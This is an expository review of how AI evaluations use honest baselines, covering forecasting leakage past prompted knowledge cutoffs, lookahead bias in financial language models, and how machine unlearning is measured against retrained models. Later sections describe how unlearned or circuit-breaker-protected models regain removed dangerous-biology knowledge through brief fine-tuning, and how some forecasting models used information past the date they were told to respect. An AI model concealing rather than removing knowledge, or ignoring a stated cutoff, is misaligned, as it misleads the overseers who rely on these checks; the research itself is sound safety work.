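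### Harder questions or leaked answers

The later questions may have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this with human forecasts on Metaculus, counting only those from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores are close to the 0.25 that anyone can get on any set of questions by always answering 50%. If people can barely predict either group, we can't learn much from their scores about which is harder for a model.

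Another problem is that the date in the prompt makes the later questions harder. A model that followed the date perfectly would be forecasting up to 16 months ahead on the earlier questions and about two years or more on the later ones, so it should do worse on the later ones even without a leak. The human forecasters didn't have this handicap. But the models didn't always follow the date on the later questions either. When asked whether Israel and Lebanon would agree to a ceasefire by January 2025, one Gemini model cited a news report from November 2024. Using information from after the date in the prompt improves the baseline and makes the gap look smaller.

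The best answer to the objection is a comparison of two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had trained on text from that period and GPT-5.1 had not:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Brier, late-2024 questions | Brier, questions after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About the end of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

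The questions are the same, so their difficulty and their distance from January 2023 can't explain the difference of 0.068. DeepSeek doesn't seem to be the better forecaster in general, because it scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that each model could not have known about. If questions about those events serve as control items, the corrected excess is 0.068 + 0.02, or about 0.09.

But the models come from different developers and differ in far more than their cutoffs. DeepSeek might be better on the subjects that happened to come up in late 2024. It might also have trained on news from October and November without seeing how a December event turned out. Using that knowledge breaks the rule in the prompt, but it isn't the same as recalling a memorized answer. The comparison is also reported without the number of questions or a margin of error. Testing two versions of one model,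 identical except that one stopped training on new text in September, would resolve most of these problems.

Zhang and Stadie show that knowledge of the run-up can be mistaken for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have leaked. When they split each model's questions by date, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd of human forecasters. A model knows more about the world one month after its cutoff than a year after, and this alone produced a pattern that evaluators usually read as leakage. These gaps are not much smaller than the 0.067 that the non-reasoning models showed under a prompted cutoff, though the two studies measure slightly different things.

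They also prove that asking more questions can't solve the problem. Suppose a model averages 0.11 on events before its cutoff. An honest version of it might have scored anywhere from 0.11 to 1, where lower is better, so the leak could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.89. More questions measure the 0.11 more precisely but do not narrow that range. If the evaluator assumes that an honest model would do no worse than saying 50% every time, the possible improvement is between 0 and 0.14.

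The evaluator therefore needs a reference from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie offer two that can measure the leak. One is the cutoff date. Background knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data, but memorized answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that point measures the leak there. Li and colleagues report such rises, about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 after September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek after January 2025. The rises come at different dates, which is evidence against a general change in difficulty. However, quarterly averages can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep rise over several months.

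The other reference is a second model that is clean over the whole period and whose background knowledge fades at the same rate. The evaluator subtracts the second model's change in score from the suspect model's change. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge, the subtraction removes too little and the leak looks larger than it is.

When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in twin models, their methods tracked the size of the leak and detected none in the clean twin. On frontier models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five models with suspicious gaps, they found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested. This doesn't rule out leakage about older events in those five models, because a leak should be weakest for the last few months before a cutoff, when little has yet been written online about what happened.

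### What a prompt can suppress

Telling a model to forget works better on a fact than on the fact's consequences. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes three sets of questions for models told that their knowledge ends on an invented date. The first set directly tests facts that later changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second tests what words meant at the time, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The third tests events that a later development altered. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after that cutoff.

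Across DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, the instruction succeeded for 82.5% of the facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the altered events. The questions about altered events offered two answers, so a model choosing at random would have given the expected answer about half the time. Most forecasting questions resemble these, because the forbidden information affects the answer without appearing in the question.

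Reasoning models did much better on the altered events, at 70% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% to 53% for OpenAI's o3. This seems to conflict with their larger gaps in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. One possible explanation is that a reasoning model can use its knowledge that a pandemic later delayed the Games to work out that the question calls for the original date. A forecasting question has no single expected answer, since an honest forecaster might reasonably say 30% or 60%. Neither study tested this explanation or compared its results with a model whose training data actually ended at the earlier date.

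Other researchers have tried to detect the leak or remove it through training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's stated reasons into claims, finds when each became knowable, and weights each claim by its influence on the prediction. This is more informative than counting mentions of later events, but it depends on the model stating its reasons, and a forecast can use leaked information even when the stated reasons show none.

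*TEMPO* (2026) trains models further to respect a cutoff, and reports that measured leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Letting models search for articles with a date filter often increased leakage, because discussions of later events got through. The trained models ranked stocks 27–31% better than a control with no knowledge, which the paper takes as confirmation of genuine prediction. But a model with leaked information would also beat that control. An honest baseline needs access to all the information that the model may legitimately use.

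### Lookahead tests in finance

Economists train yearly language models to avoid lookahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa (2024, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*) test for this bias by asking a model to predict things nobody could have predicted. They gave the model transcripts of earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked for the main risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

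They also asked the model to name the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives, based on the candidates' biographies. In races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, the model was right 70% to 80% of the time. If these races were coin flips beforehand, the honest limit is 50%. That assumption could be slightly wrong if, for instance, sitting members win more than half of close races. Testing a simple predictor that uses only incumbency would show how much this matters.

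Telling the model not to use future information did not eliminate the leak in Sarkar and Vafa's tests. Removing company names did not reliably fix it either, because the model could still identify 70% of the companies from what was said on the call.

Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures a model's memory separately for each company and date. They give Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". Its lookahead propensity (LAP) is the total probability it gives to "up" and "down". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan.

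The next step is to see whether the model's forecasts from news headlines work better where its memory is stronger:

$$r = \beta_1 F + \beta_2\,\text{LAP} + \beta_3\,(F\times\text{LAP}) + \text{error}$$

Here $r$ is the next day's return and $F$ is the forecast, which is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. A positive $\beta_3$ is the sign of leakage. On average, returns were 0.21 percentage points higher for each one-step increase in the forecast. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP added 0.067 points to that difference, or about 32%. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' investment, the equivalent increase was 12% and only just statistically significant.

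After the model's December 2023 cutoff, $\beta_3$ was no longer significant, as Gao and colleagues expected. But LAP also fell almost to zero at that point, leaving hardly any variation to detect an effect, whatever its cause. A more convincing result is that the model's answers to the memory question predicted returns without any headline. This blind baseline did better than chance, although a model that had not seen the outcomes should be able to infer almost nothing about the next day's price from a name and a date.

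Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the memory while the model writes. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for each token. One run has the financial data. The other has only the company, the date and a prompt that the researchers optimized to bring out memories of past prices. FinCAD then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens:

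$$\ell_{\text{adjusted}} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{memory}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ rises when the model is more confident about a company on a particular date than it usually is about that company. This is meant to remove memorized information about specific dates but keep general assessments, such as that NVIDIA is a strong company.

In simulated trading of five large American stocks from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's portfolios by 45% on average. In NVIDIA, \$100,000 grew to \$237,000 instead of \$1,089,000. Lower profits alone don't show that FinCAD removed memories, because any damage to the model could have the same effect. FinCAD barely changed the model's results in 2025, after the model's cutoff. But it mostly switches itself off after the cutoff, with $\alpha$ at or near zero, so this doesn't show that it is harmless when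 on. With $\alpha$ fixed at a positive value, the change in average accuracy on general benchmarks ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3, depending on the model. One model lost 21 points on school mathematics.

Li, Wang and Ma also compared how eleven models ranked in the old period with how they ranked in 2025, when no model could have known the prices. The rank correlation was 0.779 without any correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.547 when they hid the companies' names and to 0.482 when they strengthened the instruction to ignore the future. The stronger instruction therefore made the old results a worse guide to later performance than no correction did. The gain from FinCAD disappears without Qwen2.5-14B, and each result comes from a single run. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they have no counterfactual against which to measure how much of a profit came from memory.

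Merchant and Levy (2025) use a similar method in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*. They fine-tune two small models, one on the material to forget and the other on material to keep, and add the difference between their logits to the logits of a large model. They compared the result with a retrained model, but only on a general unlearning benchmark. In their financial tests, the method made the large model suggest fewer of the mergers it had memorized, but there was no retrained model to show how many it would have suggested without having memorized them.

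### Unlearning before a test

Unlearning changes what the model can do as well as what it writes. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to imitate a beginner, because a model that only acts like one still has all its abilities.

A model can still score well on material it has completely forgotten. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to rank stocks by how much their prices would fluctuate, then retrained them without the data for 2020. In one case, the rank correlation between forecast and actual fluctuations in 2020 was 0.55 for the original model and 0.51 for the retrained one. An evaluator who expected a model ignorant of 2020 to score near zero would have mistaken the 0.51 for a sign of leakage.

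*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) uses unlearning to repair a test of image recognition. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. It can sort photographs into classes by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a beagle". Its accuracy without labelled examples is called zero-shot accuracy. Few-shot methods improve on this by using labelled images, usually between one and sixteen per class.

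Researchers compare these methods on standard image collections, such as dogs, cars and flowers. CLIP has almost certainly trained on similar images, so a high score may come from that training. Kravets and colleagues therefore made CLIP unlearn each collection before the test. Their procedure estimates how much each parameter matters for the classes to be forgotten and for a sample of other classes, then shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the classes to be forgotten.

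Accuracy fell by about 55 points on average across 13 existing methods. CoOp, for instance, dropped from 71.4% to about 15%. SEPRES, the team's new method, dropped only from 75.4% to 56.4%.

To find out whether the unlearned model was a fair substitute for one that had never seen the classes, they trained smaller versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version saw everything and then unlearned the dogs, the birds or the vehicles. The other trained without them. The results for SEPRES, in per cent and averaged over different numbers of examples, were:

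| Classes | Few-shot accuracy, unlearned | Few-shot accuracy, excluded | Zero-shot accuracy, unlearned | Zero-shot accuracy, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 16.95 | 9.66 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Birds | 34.71 | 17.51 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Vehicles | 24.20 | 19.85 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Kravets and colleagues consider the two settings similar because zero-shot accuracy was low in both, the few-shot methods as a group scored about the same, and plots of the image features looked alike. They conclude that their benchmark is valid.

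For SEPRES, though, the unlearned model beat the honest baseline by 7.3 points on dogs, 17.2 on birds and 4.3 on vehicles. This excess did not appear in zero-shot accuracy, where the unlearned model scored lower than the reference. The excess also grew with the number of examples, from an average of 1.6 points across the three groups with one image per class to 17.8 points with sixteen.

One explanation is that some knowledge of the classes survived the unlearning and the labelled images helped restore it, as in relearning. Another is that the unlearned model was better in general. It had trained on more images, and its accuracy on all the other classes was 55% against 48% in the dog experiment, 56% against 52% for birds and 56% against 53% for vehicles. Better general features would help it learn any new class, and would probably help more when it had more examples. If that were the only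 cause, dogs should show the largest excess, but birds do. Three groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially as the paper reports no repeat of the training from scratch.

The results for SEP fit neither explanation well. SEPRES is SEP plus a trainable correction to CLIP's representation of the class names, so surviving knowledge or better features should have helped SEP too. But with SEP alone, the unlearned model averaged less than the reference on all three groups, with 6.5% against 8.3% on dogs, 12.3% against 13.3% on birds and 7.9% against 12.3% on vehicles. With TaskRes, the method that inspired the correction, the unlearned model did score above the reference with sixteen images, at 16.4% against 8.8%. The unlearning may have mainly broken the connection between images and class names while leaving the image features usable. A method that can adjust the representation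 of the class names could then repair the connection.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training the excluded model on extra images of other classes until it matched the unlearned one on everything but the missing group. They would then run SEPRES on that group and on control classes that neither model had seen. If the unlearned model still led on the missing group but not on the control classes, surviving knowledge would be the likely cause. A lead on both would suggest better general features. They could also apply the unlearning procedure to a model that had never seen the missing group, since any change in its few-shot scores would be a side effect of the procedure.

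Whatever the cause, SEPRES's advantage looks larger than it is on the unlearned models. Averaged over the three groups, SEPRES scored 25.3% on those models, against 10.1% for the next best method. On the models trained without the classes, it still came first, but with 15.7% against 11.3% for SEP, which had come fifth on the unlearned models.

### Unlearning a discovery

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning to test whether a model can derive a scientific result or only recall it. A result nobody has found before can't have leaked, but a test with known answers has to use published results.

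The evaluator first lists everything that would give the result away, which Yang calls the result's forget-closure. For a theorem, this includes the statement, its proofs, paraphrases of both, and the intermediate results that lead to it. The evaluator makes the model unlearn all of it, gives the model only basic axioms and tools, and asks it to derive the result. One suggested trial uses a theorem of moderate difficulty and checks the proof with a program such as Lean. Another uses the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text, with hidden tests of correctness and speed.

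Yang would count a success as evidence of derivation only if audits found no trace of the forgotten material. The audits include paraphrased questions, probes of the model's internal activity, and brief further training to see whether the memory returns. The paper reports no experiments, and its audits do not use a model trained from scratch without the result.

Such a control would make the outcome much easier to interpret. Suppose the unlearned model derives the algorithm in 40 of 100 attempts. If a clean twin succeeds in 38, the unlearning probably worked and the derivation is within the model's ability. If the twin succeeds in only 5, the unlearned model probably kept some of what it was meant to forget. If the twin succeeds in 70, the unlearning damaged the model's reasoning, so its 60 failures are weak evidence of what a model like it could discover. Audits alone might not be enough,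 since the unlearned model in the CLIP experiment performed no better than the reference until it received some examples.

The control cannot correct a bad forget-closure. If the evaluator uses the same list to filter the twin's training data, any giveaway missing from it will help both models equally and produce no excess. A list that is too long removes ideas that an honest derivation needs. A dated model such as talkie needs no list if its training data end before the discovery, but it may be too weak to make the derivation.

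Small clean twins have the same problem. If both models fail every time, we learn nothing by comparing them, so a first trial would need a result easy enough for a small model to derive occasionally.

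## Judging unlearning against a retrained model

Developers also use unlearning on models they intend to release. A person may ask a company to delete their data, or a developer may want to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The honest baseline is the retrained model, often called the oracle, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

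### Why the lowest score is the wrong target

As Ye's models showed with the market data for 2020, a model that never saw the forget set can still do well on it. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports these accuracies, in per cent, for a classifier with a 1% forget set:

| Model | Retain set | Forget set | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| Retrained | 100.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
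| Fine-tuned | 97.4 | 94.7 | 90.9 |
| LUR, an unlearning method | 74.1 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

The retrained model's training data excludes the forget set, so the model scores about the same on the forget set as on the test data. LUR has the lowest forget-set score, but only because it made the model worse on all the data.

The fine-tuned model scores only 0.5 points above the retrained one on the forget set, but 3.4 points below it on the test data. With the test data as control items, the corrected excess is (94.7 − 94.2) − (90.9 − 94.3), or 3.9 points. General damage also lowered the fine-tuned model's forget-set score, which hid what it had retained from that data. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell training examples from unseen ones, supports this reading. Its AUC was 54.8% on the fine-tuned model and 50.0% on the retrained one, where 50% is guessing.

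Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, report scores for a language model made to forget a set of news articles. On questions about those articles, the original model scored 0.644 out of 1. The retrained model still scored 0.328, perhaps because other articles cover some of the same facts. A model trained with gradient ascent, which lowers the probability the model gives to the forgotten text, scored 0 on these questions and on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

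An unlearned model can correctly score zero on the forget set and still make mistakes that reveal the influence of the removed data. If a developer removes a whole class of images, such as automobiles, a retrained classifier has no automobile label. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that the retrained classifier often labels automobiles as a similar class, such as trucks. Many unlearned classifiers don't make the same mistakes. The paper's attack uses a model's predictions on related classes to detect whether the missing class once influenced it, which an evaluator would miss by checking only that the model no longer recognized automobiles.

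### Comparing two sets of training runs

Retrained models differ from one seed to the next, so an unlearned model can't be expected to equal any particular one. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, instead compare the whole range of models that each process might produce. Unlearning succeeds to the degree $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

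$$\Pr[\text{retrained}\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If $\delta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely from one process as from the other. If both are 0, the two processes are equivalent.

A competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference was based on this definition and drew nearly 1,200 teams. The teams received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs, and had to remove the influence of some of those people in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. To score an entry, the organisers trained many original models with different seeds and applied the team's method to each. They also trained many models without the forget set.

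For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct answer. They then tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart, such as calling a model "unlearned" if its confidence exceeded some threshold. If a rule mistakes a share $a$ of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share $b$ of the retrained models for unlearned ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

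Suppose $\delta$ is 0 and a rule misjudges 10% of the unlearned models and 20% of the retrained ones. The two logarithms are 1.5 and 2.1, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the larger, 2.1. A rule that guesses at random misjudges half of each group and gives an estimate of 0. The organisers kept the highest estimate for each photograph, since good unlearning should withstand the strongest attack, and combined these estimates into a forgetting score. They then multiplied that score by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test data, so that damaging the model would lower a team's score.

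Keeping the strongest rule makes $\hat\varepsilon$ too high when there are few models, because one of many rules will separate two small groups by chance. A null test that compares two groups of retrained models would measure this effect. The bigger obstacle is the cost of retraining a large language model many times.

### Forget quality and privacy leakage

Benchmarks for language models usually use a single retrained model that takes little compute to train. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune an existing model on all the authors. To get the reference, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the authors except those in the forget set. They don't have to repeat the pretraining, because a model older than the benchmark can't have learned about its invented authors.

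TOFU's measure of success is called forget quality. For each question in the forget set, researchers calculate a truth ratio, which compares the probability that the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a correct one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

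$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retrained}}(x)\big|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of $x$ or less. The forget quality is the test's p-value, often written as its base-10 logarithm, so that 0 means a perfect match and a large negative number means a poor match.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. If $D$ is 0.2 and the forget set has 200 questions, the p-value is about 0.0007, and the unlearning clearly fails. With the same gap and only 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the p-value is about 0.4. A high forget quality may therefore just mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Even so, all twelve methods Luong and Chen tested scored poorly, with the best averaging −2.07, equivalent to a p-value below 0.01.

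MUSE, a benchmark that includes the news articles, measures privacy leakage with a membership inference attack. In this case the AUC is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never trained on. The score is

$$\text{privacy leakage} = 100\times\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

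Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. Before unlearning, the forget set looks far more familiar than new text, so the AUC might be 0.01 and the score −98. If unlearning raises the AUC to 0.4, the score is −20, and if it raises it to 0.75, the score is +50.

Dividing by the retrained model's AUC matters when the two sets of passages differ in difficulty. If the forgotten passages are written in an unusual style, they may score as less familiar even with a model trained on neither set, and that model's AUC might be 0.6. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5 would then score −17. Its AUC would match random guessing, but the forgotten passages would still score as more familiar than they would if the model had never been trained on them.

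### Overshooting the reference

A negative privacy leakage means that the model still retains some of the forget set, while a positive one means that it assigns the forgotten passages lower probabilities than text it has never seen. The positive case is also an excess over the honest baseline, if a lower score on the forget set counts as better, because a model with no information about the passages could not single them out for unusually low probabilities. Anyone who suspects that a passage was removed can check for such probabilities, so pushing them too low can expose the data that the developer wanted to hide.

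$\hat\varepsilon$ and forget quality can't distinguish the two failures, because both measure only the size of the mismatch. Luong and Chen used privacy leakage to show how easily a method passes from one to the other. They applied several methods to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 5% of TOFU's authors as the forget set, and changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step:

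| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −100 | −70 | +8 | +37 | +52 |
| WGA | −100 | −94 | −28 | +36 | +54 |
| SimNPO | −100 | −100 | −99 | −99 | −95 |
| SHIFT | −97 | −74 | −23 | +6 | +6 |

NPO, WGA and SimNPO all train the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability, but nothing in that objective stops the probability from falling below the retrained model's level. NPO comes close to that level at a learning rate of 0.00002, but a developer without a retrained model wouldn't know to choose that setting. Choosing by the benchmark's overall score, which combines forgetting with general ability, would lead to the wrong setting. WGA's best overall score was 0.692, at a privacy leakage of +54, while the retrained model scored only 0.641.

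Luong and Chen's own method, SHIFT, moves the fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, then briefly trains on the retain set. Knowledge that doesn't return presumably came from the forget set alone. SHIFT uses the resulting change in the model's predictions to estimate what a retrained model would predict, then trains the model towards that estimate. Because SHIFT has a target, more training shouldn't carry the model far past the reference, and at the higher learning rates the model stays close to it.

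A model that matches the retrained model on one measure may not match it on others. At a learning rate of 0.00002, SHIFT's average distance from the retrained model on four other measures of forgetting was only 0.006 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its privacy leakage was −23. On the news articles, SHIFT removed 91% of the original model's excess in reciting the text but only 23% of its excess in answering questions about the text.

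Small scores in the table may be noise. Each figure comes from one run, and even a second retrained model would probably not score exactly 0. With 200 forgotten and 200 unseen questions, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, or 6 points of privacy leakage. Some of that error cancels because both models are tested on the same questions, but scores of +6 and +8 are still hard to distinguish from a perfect match.

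### Relearning speed

A model may answer like the retrained one and still hold information that brief further training can bring back. Vikram Chundawat and colleagues proposed a measure of this called the anamnesis index, after the Greek word for recollection:

$$\text{anamnesis index} = \frac{\text{training steps the unlearned model needs}}{\text{training steps the retrained model needs}}$$

Each count is the number of training steps a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forget set. If the retrained model needs 40 steps and the unlearned one needs 10, the index is 0.25, which suggests that some of the material remains. An index far above 1 is also a mismatch, because the unlearning has made the material harder to learn than if the model had never seen it.

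Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, instead fix the amount of training and compare how much the unlearned and retrained models recover. A ratio above 1 is a sign that the unlearned model kept some of what it was meant to forget. They tested image-generating models, some of which had to forget the digit 1 and others male faces. Each model then trained for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten digit or faces. For faces, the unlearned models recovered 1.33 to 1.53 times as much as the retrained one, so they had probably kept some of the information.

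For digits, the ratios were between 0 and 0.32, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign of successful unlearning. But the ratio of 0 comes from gradient ascent, which left the model unable to produce recognizable digits. The methods that kept good image quality recovered only about a quarter as much as a model that had never seen a 1. That rules out easily recovered knowledge, but it doesn't make the unlearned models equivalent to the retrained one. Each ratio also comes from a single run and 128 generated images.

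### The same outputs from different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model's outputs match the oracle's almost perfectly. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the oracle in the same way.

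Finally, all three models trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The model that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed.

The formerly bilingual model should pass any test based only on outputs, including forget quality and privacy leakage. The NeurIPS definition covers a model's weights, but the competition measured only its outputs, so this model would pass the competition's test without meeting the definition.

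The bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which might have made it faster at learning anything, but a second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. The researchers trained one model on arithmetic and English text, and gave the oracle more English in place of multiplication and division. Both trained for 1,000 steps. The model that had known multiplication and division still relearned them faster than the oracle learned them, even after it had learned to copy the oracle.

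Lee and colleagues turn the result into a method. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a randomly initialised network to copy the unlearned model. The new network reproduces the visible behaviour but lacks most of the hidden ability. In some of the tests, it relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. Another version uses less computing by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. At its strongest setting, this version matched the oracle's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computing needed for retraining. The saving in computing is modest, but the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the training data instead of filtering all of it.

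### When the test teaches the answers

A weakness of relearning tests is that a model trained on the unlearned facts will reproduce them afterwards, whether or not they were still in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a reliable baseline, the number of training steps needed to relearn the facts can't show whether they were hidden or removed. They instead train the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first group.

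They also define removal without mentioning a retrained model. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that has fully unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that are not predictably different. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, meaning that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ contain no information about the answer $Y$. A model with scrambled weights would also pass, so this tests only removal, not whether the rest of the model still works.

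Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the unlearned models on 628 of the facts targeted for unlearning and tested them on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions had four options, so guessing inflates this percentage. If the original model reached 70%, a model that guessed at random would score 25%, which is 36% of the original's accuracy but still well below 88%.

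To check that the facts couldn't be inferred from one another, the researchers made up birthdays for fictional people. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They couldn't run the same control for historical dates or science questions because it would have required a model pretrained without those facts. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the made-up birthdays, which matter least in practice.

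Results for the birthdays also differed from those for the other facts. Deeb and Roger first taught Llama the birthdays by fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods then kept recovery below 35%. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so benchmarks that rely on fine-tuning, such as TOFU, could make unlearning look more durable than it is.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the missing control matters. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors improved significantly, although it had never seen anything about them. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model could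 improve for the same reason, and an evaluator might mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

Prompts can raise scores in a similar way. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a biology test until it had memorized the answers, then searched for a string of text that helped it with seven of the questions. Adding this string before the questions raised an ordinary copy of the model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried information about the test into the model. The string might also have made the ordinary model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Testing a string made without the memorized answers would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

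Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible, and *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the relearning data contain no direct information about the test questions. Giving the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned model addresses the problem more completely, because both models then gain any information the test adds.

Luong and Chen did this with TOFU. They trained each model on half of the forgotten authors and tested it on the other half. These are the results for extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes a memorized answer:

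| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| Retrained | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| NPO | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| SHIFT | 0.056 | 0.065 |

RMU disrupts a model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten. With a score of 0.029, the model treated with RMU seemed to have forgotten more than the retrained model, which had never seen the material. That score was a warning sign, and relearning confirmed that the RMU model had retained the material, since it then completed the answers far more readily than the retrained model did. The retrained model's score rose by only 0.01, which shows that it learned little from the test itself.

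In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) retrain image classifiers without real examples. A classifier's final layer turns a list of numbers describing an image into a label. They feed random lists of numbers into this layer and note which labels it gives with high and low confidence. They then retrain the layer to keep the confident labels but assign the uncertain cases to the forgotten class. If the model now recognizes real images of that class, the earlier layers must still separate them from other images.

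Even this doesn't prove that the model retains information about the class. A network can learn features from cats and horses that also distinguish dogs, so a model retrained without dogs may gain some ability to recognize them. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's score. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery of the forgotten class, but only some scored above the retrained model. For the others, the recovery is not evidence that the model retained information about the class.

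### Models that never had the knowledge

To judge whether a language model has unlearned something from pretraining, an evaluator ideally needs a second model pretrained without that material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several such models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered out documents related to dangerous biology, more than 8% of the pretraining documents, but kept the number of training tokens the same for all models. The filtering had no visible effect on the models' general abilities.

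The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, have typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues compared their models with one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers trained the models on a general collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, but the circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working. Feng and colleagues' objection has little force here, because general articles are unlikely to teach the answers to a specialised biology test, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge all along.

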